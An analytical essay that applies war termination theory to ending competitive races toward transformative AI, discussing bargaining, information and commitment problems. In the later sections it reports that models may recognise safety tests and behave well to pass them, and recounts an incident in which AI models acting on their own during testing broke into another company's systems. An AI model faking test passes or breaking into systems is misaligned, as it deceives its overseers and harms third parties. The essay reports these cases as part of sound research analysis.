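# How competitive races toward transformative AI could be brought to an end

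## The races under way and the theory of how wars end

Companies and governments are competing to build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change economies and the balance of power on the scale of the industrial revolution. The competition is a race if each side moves faster, or takes more risk, than it would without rivals. Nobody can observe how the racers would behave without rivals, so the next best evidence is what they report about themselves. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). It asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development should that become necessary. The signatories said that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure"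 (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). The same week, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told reporters that pacing AI development was in everyone's interest.

Political scientists know this pattern from war, where two sides keep fighting despite heavy losses even though some settlement would leave both better off. War termination theory explains when and how such wars end. Judging whether its explanations also apply to AI requires knowing who is racing and what they are racing for.

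### Who is racing, and for what

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two races, one between around five companies ("perhaps just two—at most a dozen") and another between the United States and China. The number of companies depends on which ones count as frontier developers, the companies or state programmes that build the most capable AI models of their day. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) puts three American companies in that class: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI also build models, with less success.

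Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, cuts the list further, to Anthropic and Google, on financial grounds. Anthropic raised $107 billion around its stock market debut in November 2026. OpenAI has no comparable access to public capital, took in $10 billion in the third quarter against Anthropic's $17 billion, and ran far larger operating losses. This is a forecast based on the companies' accounts, though, and OpenAI is still in the race. Pejic says ChatGPT still leads among consumers.

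China, by contrast, has dozens of companies that produce competitive models, by Gul's count. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are known abroad, and Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei also maintain their own model families. Meituan, a food-delivery company, joined them in June 2026 with a model trained entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of the month, it was among the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Gul sees the number of companies as a national strength, since China would remain at the frontier even if one or two failed. But it also makes the race harder to end, because a deal would have to include more parties, and they compete with one another as fiercely as with the Americans.

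The companies race for customers and capital. Capital buys computing power, which helps them build better models, and better models attract more customers and capital. The larger prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and superintelligence, which would be far more capable still. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that some people believe the first country to get there could dominate the world. President Trump has expressed a similar idea: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI.

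It is less clear that China is racing toward the same goal. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and Gul finds that Chinese efforts focus more on practical uses and on spreading AI through the economy. If they are right, the United States is racing partly against a Chinese push that has not begun. Scholars also disagree about how much the winner would gain. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon contends that AGI will not overturn mutual nuclear vulnerability, the condition in which two nuclear powers can each devastate the other. If so, a country that came second would still have its nuclear deterrent, and would therefore have less reason to race.

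The race between companies and the race between states each give people in the other a reason to hurry. In early 2025 DeepSeek's R1 model did well enough to suggest that China was close behind. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes something of a panic in the United States, where many people called on the government to make sure that America prevailed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, cited DeepSeek as a reason to cut China's access to advanced chips further.

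Conversely, some use the contest between states to argue against rules for companies. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that AI rules would help China gain superiority. Ferguson reports that the fund raised more than $125 million in a year. In May 2026 Trump postponed an executive order on government review of new models, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The weaker order he signed in June asks some companies to submit powerful models voluntarily, 30 days before release.

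Ferguson concludes that a détente between the superpowers would take pressure off the companies. It would probably relieve some of the pressure, but not all of it, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still compete for the same customers even if China had no AI industry.

### What would count as an end

By the definition above, a race ends when the rivals stop pushing one another to go faster or take more risk, even if work on AI continues. A settlement is any arrangement, written or tacit, under which rivals stop or slow a contest that none of them has won. Settlements can take several forms.

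A pause is a halt to work that makes frontier models more capable, while other work continues. In a verified pause, each side can also check that the others have halted. In June 2026, Anthropic leaders Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in a company post that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to To Vima. Scientific American reported the company's conditions, which were that the leading labs take part and that there be a credible way to show they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician the magazine consulted, doubted that Anthropic meant it and said there was "zero chance" of any slowdown.

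Under pacing, a milder approach, frontier models keep improving but more slowly. Amodei (2026) called for this in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, so that work on preventing risks could keep up, and wrote that progress would still seem fast. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed principles for legislation and voluntary steps by his own company. Some proposals fall between pacing and a pause. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his team have written a scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China strike a verified deal to ban runaway "intelligence explosions", the self-feeding growth that might follow once AI systems design their successors. According to 80000_Hours (2026), in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, superintelligence still arrives in the scenario, but in 2040 and after a cautious decade of safety work.

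Rivals can also merge. A proposal in Lawfare would combine the talent, knowledge and intellectual property of a leading American and a leading Chinese lab, with OpenAI and DeepSeek as the example and "OpenSeek" as a possible name. The joint lab is supposed to have advantages over its global competitors, so the merger would still leave it with rivals. A merger ends a race only if it includes everyone close enough to the front to matter. The same limit applies when a lab drops out. If OpenAI left the race tomorrow, Anthropic and Google would still be competing with each other.

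A race can also end without an agreement. One side may win by building something that gives it a lead its rivals can't close, or someone may force a racer to stop through law, sabotage or attack. Rendall and colleagues consider cyberattacks and strikes on data centres, and find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They are less sure that the two countries would hold back if one side seemed about to gain a decisive advantage.

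The race could also end through exhaustion. Ferguson lists what it consumes: training data, advanced chips and the machines that make them, electricity, a few hundred elite engineers, and capital markets that would have to finance up to $9 trillion of spending in five years. Any of these could run short, and technical progress could stall. But exhaustion removes only the means to race, not the motive, so new money or a new method could restart it.

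### Fearon's puzzle

Why don't the racers agree on a slower pace, if so many of them would prefer one? Fearon (1995) set out the standard form of this question for war in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Both sides know before a war starts that fighting will take lives and money. They could avoid those losses by accepting at the outset whatever terms the war would end on. Explaining war therefore requires identifying what prevents them from doing so.

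For Fearon, an explanation of war must show why a bargain that both sides would have preferred was unavailable. The lack of a world government to keep the peace explains why states are free to fight, but not why they would choose war over a less destructive deal. Each side's expectation of gain, or a declining state's fear of a rising one, can make war look attractive without showing why that bargain was unavailable.

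The usual account of the AI race has the same gap. Axios calls the race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. This explains well enough why no company slows down alone, but not why they fail to slow down together, because companies and states, unlike the prisoners, can talk, sign contracts and watch what the others do.

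A small calculation shows what the two sides in a war give up. Suppose that states A and B dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability 0.6, and fighting costs each side 0.1 of the prize. Then war is worth this much to each:

- A: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 − 0.1 = 0.5
- B: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 − 0.1 = 0.3

A prefers any deal that gives it more than 0.5. B prefers any deal that leaves it more than 0.3, so A must get less than 0.7. Every split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is therefore better than war for both sides, and these splits make up the bargaining range. In Fearon's notation, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>, where *p* is A's chance of winning and the *c* terms are the costs of fighting. Its width, 0.2 here, is the sum of the two costs, which the sides save by not fighting.

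The result depends on three assumptions. The first is that there is some true probability that A would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. The second is that the prize can be divided. The third is that neither side prefers to gamble, so each likes a guaranteed half of the prize at least as much as a coin toss for all of it. Fearon compares a leader who does prefer to gamble to a compulsive gambler, and doubts that many heads of state have been like that. It is less obvious that the third assumption holds for founders and investors who have staked fortunes on being first.

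Fearon measures the costs of fighting relative to the value of the prize. If A and B come to believe that the prize is ten times as valuable as they had thought, while the costs of fighting stay the same, each side's cost falls from 0.1 of the prize to 0.01. The bargaining range then shrinks to between 0.59 and 0.61. A leader who takes "whoever wins AI, wins" literally sees the costs of racing as similarly small relative to the prize. Deals that both sides would prefer to racing still exist, but the range is so narrow that a small error about the other side's strength is enough to miss them all.

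### What keeps rivals from a deal

Since a bargaining range nearly always exists, Fearon looks for what stops rational leaders from finding a deal within it or keeping to one. His answers concern why wars start, but they also bear on how wars end. If an obstacle kept two sides from settling before the war, they can settle later only once it has gone or they have found a way around it.

One obstacle is private information, which is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and has reason to hide or exaggerate. If B now puts its own chance of winning at 0.7 while A still puts its own at 0.6, B will accept no less than 0.6 of the prize and A no less than 0.5. These demands add up to 1.1, so no split can satisfy both. In general, the range of acceptable splits vanishes once the sum of the two estimates exceeds 1 by at least the combined costs of fighting.

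The two sides can't simply share what they know, because the side that looks stronger gets better terms. Each therefore has a motive to overstate its strength, and each knows that the other does too. Fearon blames this incentive to misrepresent more than ignorance itself. The problem seems likely to arise with AI. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that measurements of what it can do are often inaccurate. A developer has tested its unreleased models, while its rivals have to guess what those models can do.

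In a commitment problem, a deal fails because one side would later gain by breaking it and cannot bind itself to keep it. This can happen even when the sides agree on all the facts. Fearon's chief example is preventive war. A rising state would promise to behave moderately in future if its declining neighbour refrained from attacking now, but the neighbour can foresee that nothing will hold the rising state to its promise once it has risen. Powell (2006) traces several kinds of war to commitment problems, particularly those created by large, rapid shifts in the distribution of power. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors, might cause such a shift.

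Fearon's remaining explanation for war is a prize that the sides cannot divide, such as a throne. He finds it the weakest of the three, because states can pay each other, trade one issue against another, take turns or draw lots. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. When leaders do treat a stake as indivisible, Fearon suspects that the cause is usually something other than the stake itself, often domestic politics. Before the Franco-Prussian war, doubtless no one thought of having the rival candidates for the Spanish crown reign in alternate years. Powell shows that even a truly indivisible stake leaves a bargaining range.

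Only one party can be first to superintelligence, but the benefits of being first are fairly easy to divide. Rivals could hold shares in the winner, receive access to its models, or have a say in how it uses them. They would still face a commitment problem, because the winner might not honour the arrangement after winning.

Fearon treats each state as a single actor with one set of interests. He acknowledges that this leaves out cases where leaders enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. He calls such mechanisms very important in practice but sets them aside in a footnote. Later work on war termination added domestic politics, because a leader who expects to lose office over a bad peace may prefer to keep fighting. The AI race has a similar problem, since the executives, investors and politicians who set its pace bear only a small part of the risk.

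### From war to racing

Few works apply war termination theory directly to AI racing. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) comes close. It adapts signalling games from Fearon and Powell in which State A is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and State B fears that A will use it to override B's sovereignty. A tries to show that it would hold back, so that B has no reason to attack first. The paper thus addresses a war that the race might set off, and the race itself may continue even if that war is avoided. Most of what the theory implies for ending a race therefore has to be inferred from the separate literatures on war termination and AI racing, and depends on how well their terms match.

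| In war | In an AI race | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Battle | A model release, a test result, a new data centre | Shows relative strength, but developers do much of their work out of sight |
| Cost of fighting | Money spent, safety work cut short, added risk of disaster | Outsiders bear much of the risk |
| Ceasefire | A pause, or pacing | Silent guns are easier to confirm than idle research |
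| Surrender | Leaving the frontier, or selling out to a rival | Familiar among companies, with no clear equivalent for a state |
| Spoils | Customers and revenue; for states, military and political power | Nobody knows their size in advance |

AI races differ from wars in three ways. First, armies destroy each other's means of fighting, whereas a developer that loses a round keeps its chips, staff and methods, so racing does not wear the loser down as battle does. Second, many people believe that an AI race has a finish line. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic study, assumes that the contest stops when one player builds superintelligence, and leaves a race that continues afterwards to future work. Third, a race can harm everyone, including the winner. In the simple two-bloc model of *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025),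 one side eventually wins, but both run a significant risk of catastrophic misuse, a great-power war or loss of control over the AI systems. In Fearon's model of war, that shared risk is one more cost of fighting, and it widens the bargaining range for any leader who believes in it.

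## The view that races end when rivals come to agree on the facts

Private information can keep two sides from finding a deal that both would prefer to fighting. If that is the main obstacle, a contest should last until the sides have learned enough about each other to agree on who would win, which can happen without either side becoming more trusting.

The historian Geoffrey Blainey proposed this idea in *The Causes of War* (1973). Kirkus Reviews quoted his premise that "war itself is a dispute about measurements", meaning measurements of national power. He argued that nations fight when they overrate themselves and make peace when they roughly agree on their relative strength. He also concluded that a clear preponderance of power prevents war better than a balance does, which fits his premise because a large gap in strength is harder to misjudge than a small one.

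### How fighting brings estimates together

Suppose two companies are racing for a prize worth 1. Each puts its own chance of winning at 0.6, and racing costs each 0.05. Each then expects 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55 from racing and will accept no less in a deal. The two demands add up to 1.10, so no split of the prize can satisfy both.

Then B releases a model that does worse than either company expected. Both now put A's chance at 0.55 and B's at 0.45, and their demands fall:

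- A: 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.50
- B: 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40

These add up to 0.90, so any split that gives A between 0.50 and 0.60 is better for both than racing. Because racing reduces their combined payoff by 0.10, a deal is possible even if the companies disagree somewhat, as long as their estimates of their own chances add up to less than 1.10.

But some news changes both sides' estimates without reducing their disagreement. If a success by A raises A's estimate of its own chance from 0.6 to 0.7 and lowers B's estimate of its own from 0.6 to 0.5, the demands still add up to 1.10, because A's demand rises by as much as B's falls.

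Wittman (1979), in *How a War Ends*, argued that a war continues unless both sides believe that a settlement would make them better off. A reduction in hostilities may therefore prolong a war, because continuing to fight then does each side less harm. Cheap capital could prolong an AI race in the same way. If racing cost A and B just 0.01 each, they could settle only if their estimates of their own chances of winning added up to less than 1.02.

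In Fey and Ramsay's summary of the literature, neither side can credibly reveal its true strength short of war, because each has a motive to overstate it. Wagner (2000), in *Bargaining and War*, therefore treated fighting as part of the bargaining. He pointed out that nearly all wars end because the states agree to stop while they are still capable of fighting. This favours the information view because, as Fearon observes in *Fighting Rather than Bargaining*, if unenforceable promises were the only obstacle to peace, a war would end only when one side had defeated the other or when something outside the conflict made agreements enforceable.

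Learning from battle can be slow. Russia and Japan fought for eighteen months before meeting for peace talks in New Hampshire in August 1905. According to *Time to Talk*, the introduction to Eric Min's *Words of War*, the fighting gradually exposed Japan's superiority, but Tsar Nicholas II kept hoping for victory despite a long run of defeats.

Filson and Werner (2002), in *A Bargaining Model of War and Peace*, modeled how offers and battles might combine. In their model, only the side that is unsure of its opponent's strength makes offers. It starts with an offer that only a weak opponent would accept, and offers more if the opponent refuses and fights. They limited the war to two battles to keep the math manageable.

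Slantchev (2003), in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, removed that limit and let both sides make offers. An opponent can make an outrageous demand to look strong, but it can't fake a victory. Battles are partly luck, though. Suppose side A thinks its chance of winning any single battle is equally likely to be 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. If A wins three battles in a row, the probability that it faces the weakest kind of opponent rises from 33% to 69%, but there is still a 5% chance that it faces the strongest.

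Slantchev's principle of convergence is that war stops being useful once the two sides can learn nothing more from it about how likely different outcomes are. They need to agree only on the odds, not on who will eventually win. This explains why wars can end well before either side is close to defeat.

Fighting may not make the odds clear quickly. In Slantchev's original solution, the opponent's replies to offers revealed its strength within two rounds of fighting, but Slantchev (2006) published a correction after a reader found a mistake in the proof. An opponent of middling strength that makes a reasonable offer shows that it is not one of the strongest. If it is patient, it may instead make an impossible demand, as the strongest would, and wait for better terms.

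Langlois and Langlois (2011), in *Does the Principle of Convergence Really Hold?*, modeled a war in which rivals can make and accept offers at any moment. In earlier models the sides took turns, so refusing an offer meant another round of fighting before the next one. Without turns, the gradual concessions disappeared, and each side held to an extreme position for much of the war in the hope that the other would give in. AI companies don't take turns either, so in this respect the less hopeful model describes them better.

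### What the battlefield record shows

Ramsay (2008), in *Settling It on the Field*, tested these ideas on US Army data covering 379 battles between 35 pairs of opponents, from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 to the 1982 war in Lebanon. For each battle he recorded whether it was the last between that pair. He estimated how the chance of peace changed with the number of days the two had spent in battle, his measure of how much they had been able to learn. His controls included the balance of power, casualties and whether a democracy was involved.

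The theory has two versions, which differ on how the chance of peace changes as a war goes on. In the first, leaders learn from battle who would win a long war, so peace should become more likely with each day of fighting. In the second, they learn mainly about resolve, meaning how much the other side will endure to get its way. Peace should then become more likely at first, as states that were bluffing give up, and less likely later, because the states still fighting were not bluffing.

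Ramsay's results fit the version about resolve. The chance that a war would end rose over the first 30 to 40 days of battle and then fell for a long stretch. After 250 to 300 days, a war was less likely to end than after its first battle. The chance rose again only in the longest wars, probably because one side was exhausted. Surprising battle results seemed to matter little. The most extreme surprises raised the chance of peace from about 8% to 25%, but the effect was not statistically significant in his main analysis.

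The data leave out naval battles, including Japan's victory at Tsushima, and most of the wars involve Western powers or Israel. When Ramsay allowed for differences between individual wars and decades, the curve kept its shape but was no longer statistically significant. The curve is also hard to interpret, because any mixture of easy-to-end and hard-to-end wars will produce a falling curve, regardless of why some are harder to end. Ramsay accepts that long conflicts need a different explanation. His evidence supports the information view for contests that end early, but gives much less reason to expect that learning will end a long one.

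The leading AI developers have been racing for years. If bluffers tend to leave early, those still in the race are the least likely to stop after another disappointing test result.

### What rivals learn from an AI race

Much of an AI race is visible. Once a company releases a model, its rivals can try it and compare scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. Satellite images help outsiders estimate how many chips a data centre holds. But competitors see much less of unreleased models, training methods and progress on safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed that in mid-July the company was using its most capable model only internally.

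Rivals may therefore learn suddenly rather than gradually. Ramos-Mercado's *Reasons for Peace* models a war in which both sides hold out until rare news arrives from the battlefield. Then either one side concedes at once or both keep holding out. The release of DeepSeek's R1 was news of this kind, but neither side conceded.

Besides learning who is ahead, racers can learn how dangerous the prize is, which can also make a deal possible. At the start, A and B were each 60% confident of winning and could not agree. Suppose both come to believe that racing carries a 10% chance of a disaster that would destroy the prize, and that a slower pace would avoid it. Racing is now worth 0.6 × 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.49 to each. Their demands add up to 0.98, less than the whole prize, so a deal exists even though both are as overconfident as before.

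If two rivals, A and B, learn that A is ahead, B has a reason to settle, but A has a reason to ask for more. They have the same reason to stop only if they see evidence of a danger they share.

Both rivals have to believe in the risk, however. If only A believes in the 10% risk, A will accept 0.49 but B still wants 0.55, so there is no deal. If A puts the risk at 20%, it will accept as little as 0.43, which makes a deal possible, but A gets at most 0.45 of the prize because B still wants 0.55. A company that fears its own technology therefore has a reason to hide this when it bargains with rivals, while a company without that fear has a reason to talk up the danger so that others slow down. Each can then suspect that the other's warnings are a tactic.

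Diplomacy has the same problem. *Talking to Fight*, a later chapter of *Words of War*, covers 92 wars between 1823 and 2003 and finds that the course of the fighting tended to change after failed talks. Min concludes that governments also use negotiation to gain an advantage in the war. A rival might similarly use talks about AI safety to catch up.

A further objection is that rivals may not see the danger as shared. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay arguing against building superintelligence, observes that each company or country in the race believes it would be the best steward of the resulting power. If A thinks disaster is likely only if B wins, evidence of danger gives A another reason to win. Aguirre expects a widespread realisation of what AI developers are doing to create the political will to stop. For that to work, people would have to conclude that the technology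 is dangerous in anyone's hands, including their own.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

Even accurate information can do harm. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a level of capability and chooses its level of safety. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team whose capability exceeds its safety level by the most. The lower the winner's safety level, the greater the chance of a disaster that harms everyone. The teams choose once and cannot negotiate.

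The effect appears with just two teams. Suppose that capability and safety both run from 0 to 1, and that each team thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, each keeps a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If each team knows both capabilities, the team behind gives up all safety to try to overtake, so the leader can stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead. The lead averages one third, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67%.

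A team that doesn't know where the teams stand is cautious about giving up safety, because it can't tell whether doing so will change the result. Once the teams know their positions, the one behind can see exactly how much safety it must sacrifice to catch up, and the leader has to respond.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) drops the assumption that the best-performing team always wins and makes it only more likely to win. Information can then make a race safer or more dangerous, because rivals compete less hard when they learn that they are unevenly matched but cut corners on safety when they learn that they are close. The most dangerous races are usually those in which a small lead almost guarantees victory.

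Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's result therefore applies best to a final sprint, when even the smallest lead decides the winner. If luck or later effort can still change the outcome, the effect of disclosure depends on how close the race is. Both models examine how information about capability affects teams that already know how much risk each cut in safety adds and that cannot make a deal. The two papers are therefore compatible with the convergence view. Publishing detailed comparisons of rivals' AI models could speed up a close race today, but it could help the same rivals reach an agreement if they were already negotiating.

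### Whether the danger is becoming clearer

Since racers have reasons to distrust each other's warnings, shared evidence of danger will probably have to come from a third party. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes some progress toward this. In a pilot exercise, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let the same outside group, METR, which evaluates AI models, assess the risks from AI agents working inside the companies.

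An outside review of Anthropic's risk estimate could not confidently settle how large the risk is. In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low", though it said the evidence could still support "very low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that part of the report for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm. If so, the reassurance will weaken as the models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

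Test results may also become harder to interpret. In *Loss of Oversight*, a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. One difficulty is that a model may recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic's August report listed as a limitation that models might do this more often than the company believed.

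A safety test can be far less informative when the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose that a safe model passes 95% of the time and an unsafe one 40% of the time. Someone who initially thought a model equally likely to be safe or unsafe should be 70% confident that it is safe after it passes. If the unsafe model often recognises the test and behaves well, so that it passes 90% of the time, they should be only 51% confident. In Slantchev's account, battle is informative because nobody can fake a victory, whereas a model that recognises a safety test may be able to fake a pass.

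*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) also reports that, according to some testers, companies now give them far less time with models before release. It describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models, acting on their own during safety testing, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such an event is harder for rivals to dismiss than a warning, but they can still disagree about whether to blame the technology or OpenAI's precautions.

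Evidence of danger can also be valuable to competitors. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research, although METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low. The details would interest both those deciding whether to slow down and those trying to build such AI themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". Even the researchers who saw that evidence found much of it open to several interpretations, and rival companies and the Chinese government have to decide how much weight to give METR's conclusions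 without seeing it.

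## The view that races end only when promises can be enforced

Even if the American and Chinese governments both saw all of METR's evidence and agreed on who was ahead and how dangerous the technology was, they might still keep racing. Any deal would require each to rely on the other's promise to hold back, and no court could enforce those promises. If enforcement is the main obstacle, better information will not end a race unless the rivals also find a way to make their promises binding.

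### Why agreeing on the facts may not be enough

Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), gave two reasons to doubt that disagreement about the facts explains most wars. One is that many wars last too long for this explanation to fit. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. After a few years, both sides usually understand each other's strength and resolve, yet they keep fighting.

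Learning about a rival can also make war more likely. In the 1930s Britain and France made ever larger concessions to Hitler, partly because they did not know how much he wanted. As they learned how much, they became less willing to concede it. A few days before the war, the British foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler wanted to annex land in the East, "I don't see any way of accommodating him." Hitler was also unsure whether Britain would fight, which probably affected when the war began. But Powell judges that Britain and Germany would have fought eventually even if they had known everything about each other.

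Powell therefore set uncertainty aside and asked why rivals who know all the facts might still fight. Suppose that A and B divide a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow. B is strong now but declining. It would win a fight today with probability 0.8, but a fight tomorrow with probability only 0.2. Fighting costs each side 0.1 for each period that it settles, and a fight today settles both. B compares two options:

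- Fight today: 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.4
- Take all of today's prize, then rely on what it could win by fighting tomorrow: 1 + (0.2 − 0.1) = 1.1

A would promise B more than 0.1 tomorrow to avoid a war today, but B would not believe a promise of more than 0.3. A could get 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 by fighting tomorrow and will not settle for less, which leaves at most 0.3 for B. A's best believable offer is therefore worth only 1.3 to B, so B fights.

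Both would be better off if B took all of today's prize and half of tomorrow's. B would have 1.5 instead of 1.4, and A would have 0.5 instead of the 0.2 it can expect from a war today. But both know that A would have no reason to hand over half of tomorrow's prize when the time came.

Powell's general result is that rivals fight when the coming shift in power is larger than the losses peace would avoid. Here, the amount A can secure by fighting rises from 0.2 to 0.7, a shift of 0.5, while peace avoids losses of only 0.4. A smaller shift would leave room for a deal. If B's chance of winning fell only to 0.5, A could credibly promise B 0.6 tomorrow, and B would accept the total of 1.6. Greater losses from war would also make a deal possible. If each side lost 0.15 per period by fighting, war would be worth 1.3 to B, less than A's best credible offer of 1.35.

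Powell found the same mechanism where striking first brings an advantage. A side that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike. Suppose that war destroys a tenth of the prize and that whoever attacks first wins 56% of the time. Each side then expects 0.56 × 0.9 = 0.504 of the prize from attacking first, so no division can give both sides that much. Concessions can also shift power if they consist of something useful in war, such as the Golan Heights. A series of small concessions need not lead to war, but a concession that suddenly changes the military balance can.

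### A lead that may become permanent

In an AI race, the equivalent of fighting today may be attacking a rival or simply continuing to race while the odds are good. Suppose a leading developer has an 80% chance of winning if the race continues, but its rivals may catch up during a pause. In the example above, the leader could accept a pause that let a rival catch up, but not one during which the rival might secretly pull far ahead.

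The developer in second place has a similar problem. If recursive self-improvement turns a small lead into a permanent one, the follower may lose its bargaining power within months, and with it the means to hold the leader to any promise to share the benefits. The follower therefore has a reason to race harder, or to sabotage the leader, while it still can.

This argument is weaker if the loser would keep its nuclear deterrent, as Fearon expects. It is also weaker if both sides believe racing is dangerous, because they may then be able to reach a deal even if promises are no easier to enforce.

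A deal that holds can still be expensive to maintain. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. Powell treats this as a separate cause of war, since a state may prefer fighting once to paying for defence forever. A long pause in AI would be similarly expensive if each side had to keep chips and researchers ready in case the other resumed work.

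### Wars that continue because nobody trusts the peace

In *How Wars End* (2009), the political scientist Dan Reiter looked for this kind of distrust in wars. He examined leaders who kept fighting even as the costs rose and victory became less likely. The Confederacy rejected Lincoln's peace terms in February 1865, when it had clearly lost. Japan refused to negotiate for years, although many of its leaders knew as early as the Guadalcanal campaign of 1942 that they could not win. Reiter tested his explanation on more than twenty cases from wars between the American Civil War and Korea.

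His explanation combines information with commitment. News from the battlefield changes what each side demands, as the information view predicts. But a government that expects its enemy to break any peace may ignore the costs of fighting and its doubts about winning. As he explained on Rorotoko, a website where authors introduce their books, it may then seek total victory, because an enemy under occupation or under a new government can't break the agreement.

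Reiter finds that about a quarter of wars between 1815 and 1992 ended with one side conquering the other or imposing a new government on it. In the rest, both sides were still able to fight when the war ended. Reiter gives several reasons why a distrustful state might stop short of total victory. It may lose hope of winning or expect its losses to rise sharply. It may also capture territory that makes a future attack on it harder, or find a third party to enforce the peace.

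Slantchev, reviewing the book, found these reasons plausible but asked why states would have to fight first, when they could divide the important territory or bring in a third party without a war. In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) similarly objected that the theory of shifting power explains why a declining state attacks but not how fighting removes the problem that caused the attack.

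Slantchev also doubted Reiter's account of the last 15 months of the Korean War, when the treatment of prisoners was the only issue blocking a ceasefire. Reiter argued that the United States resisted a full exchange because it would have returned more soldiers to the communist side, which might then have broken the peace. Slantchev knew of no evidence that American leaders reasoned this way.

Reiter chose many of his cases because the information view explained them poorly. They are good evidence that distrust can prolong a war, but they can't show how often it does. His point about territory may also apply to AI, since a country that could cut off its rival's supply of advanced chips would depend less on the rival's promises.

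### What outside guarantees do

Civil wars provide a more systematic test of this view. Between 1940 and 1990, negotiations ended 55% of wars between states but only 20% of civil wars. *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter, 1997) attributes the difference to disarmament. Unlike states, the sides in a civil war must merge their armies to make peace, and during the merger neither can defend itself or punish the other for cheating.

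Walter studied 41 civil wars, recording whether an outside power had promised to protect the sides while they carried out a settlement. Walter rated a guarantee as weak if it was a public promise, moderate if it involved at least 500 soldiers, and strong if it involved at least 10,000. A settlement was successful only if it lasted five years. All six wars with a guarantee ended in a successful settlement, compared with two of the 35 without one. Those two were in Colombia and Yemen, where the parties had no organised armies of their own to disband.

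Stalemates and long, deadly wars were also more likely to end in settlement, but the relationship was much weaker. Walter found no clear effect from ethnic divisions or mediation. Her later book, *Committing to Peace* (2002), extended the data to 1992. The sides signed a deal in 62% of negotiations but never carried out almost half of these deals.

To check whether outside powers offer guarantees only where peace is already likely, Walter looked at just the 17 wars in which the sides had negotiated. Negotiations still succeeded in all six wars with a guarantee, against two of the other 11. She also studied what the sides negotiated over. If guarantees made no difference, the sides should have made peace as soon as they had settled their grievances, but they kept returning to their own safety. In Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, the rebel leader Robert Mugabe called the foreign troops stationed with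 his fighters "the really vital element". In Uganda, the government and the rebels agreed in December 1985 to share power and form a joint army, but they had no guarantee, and the war ended in a rebel victory.

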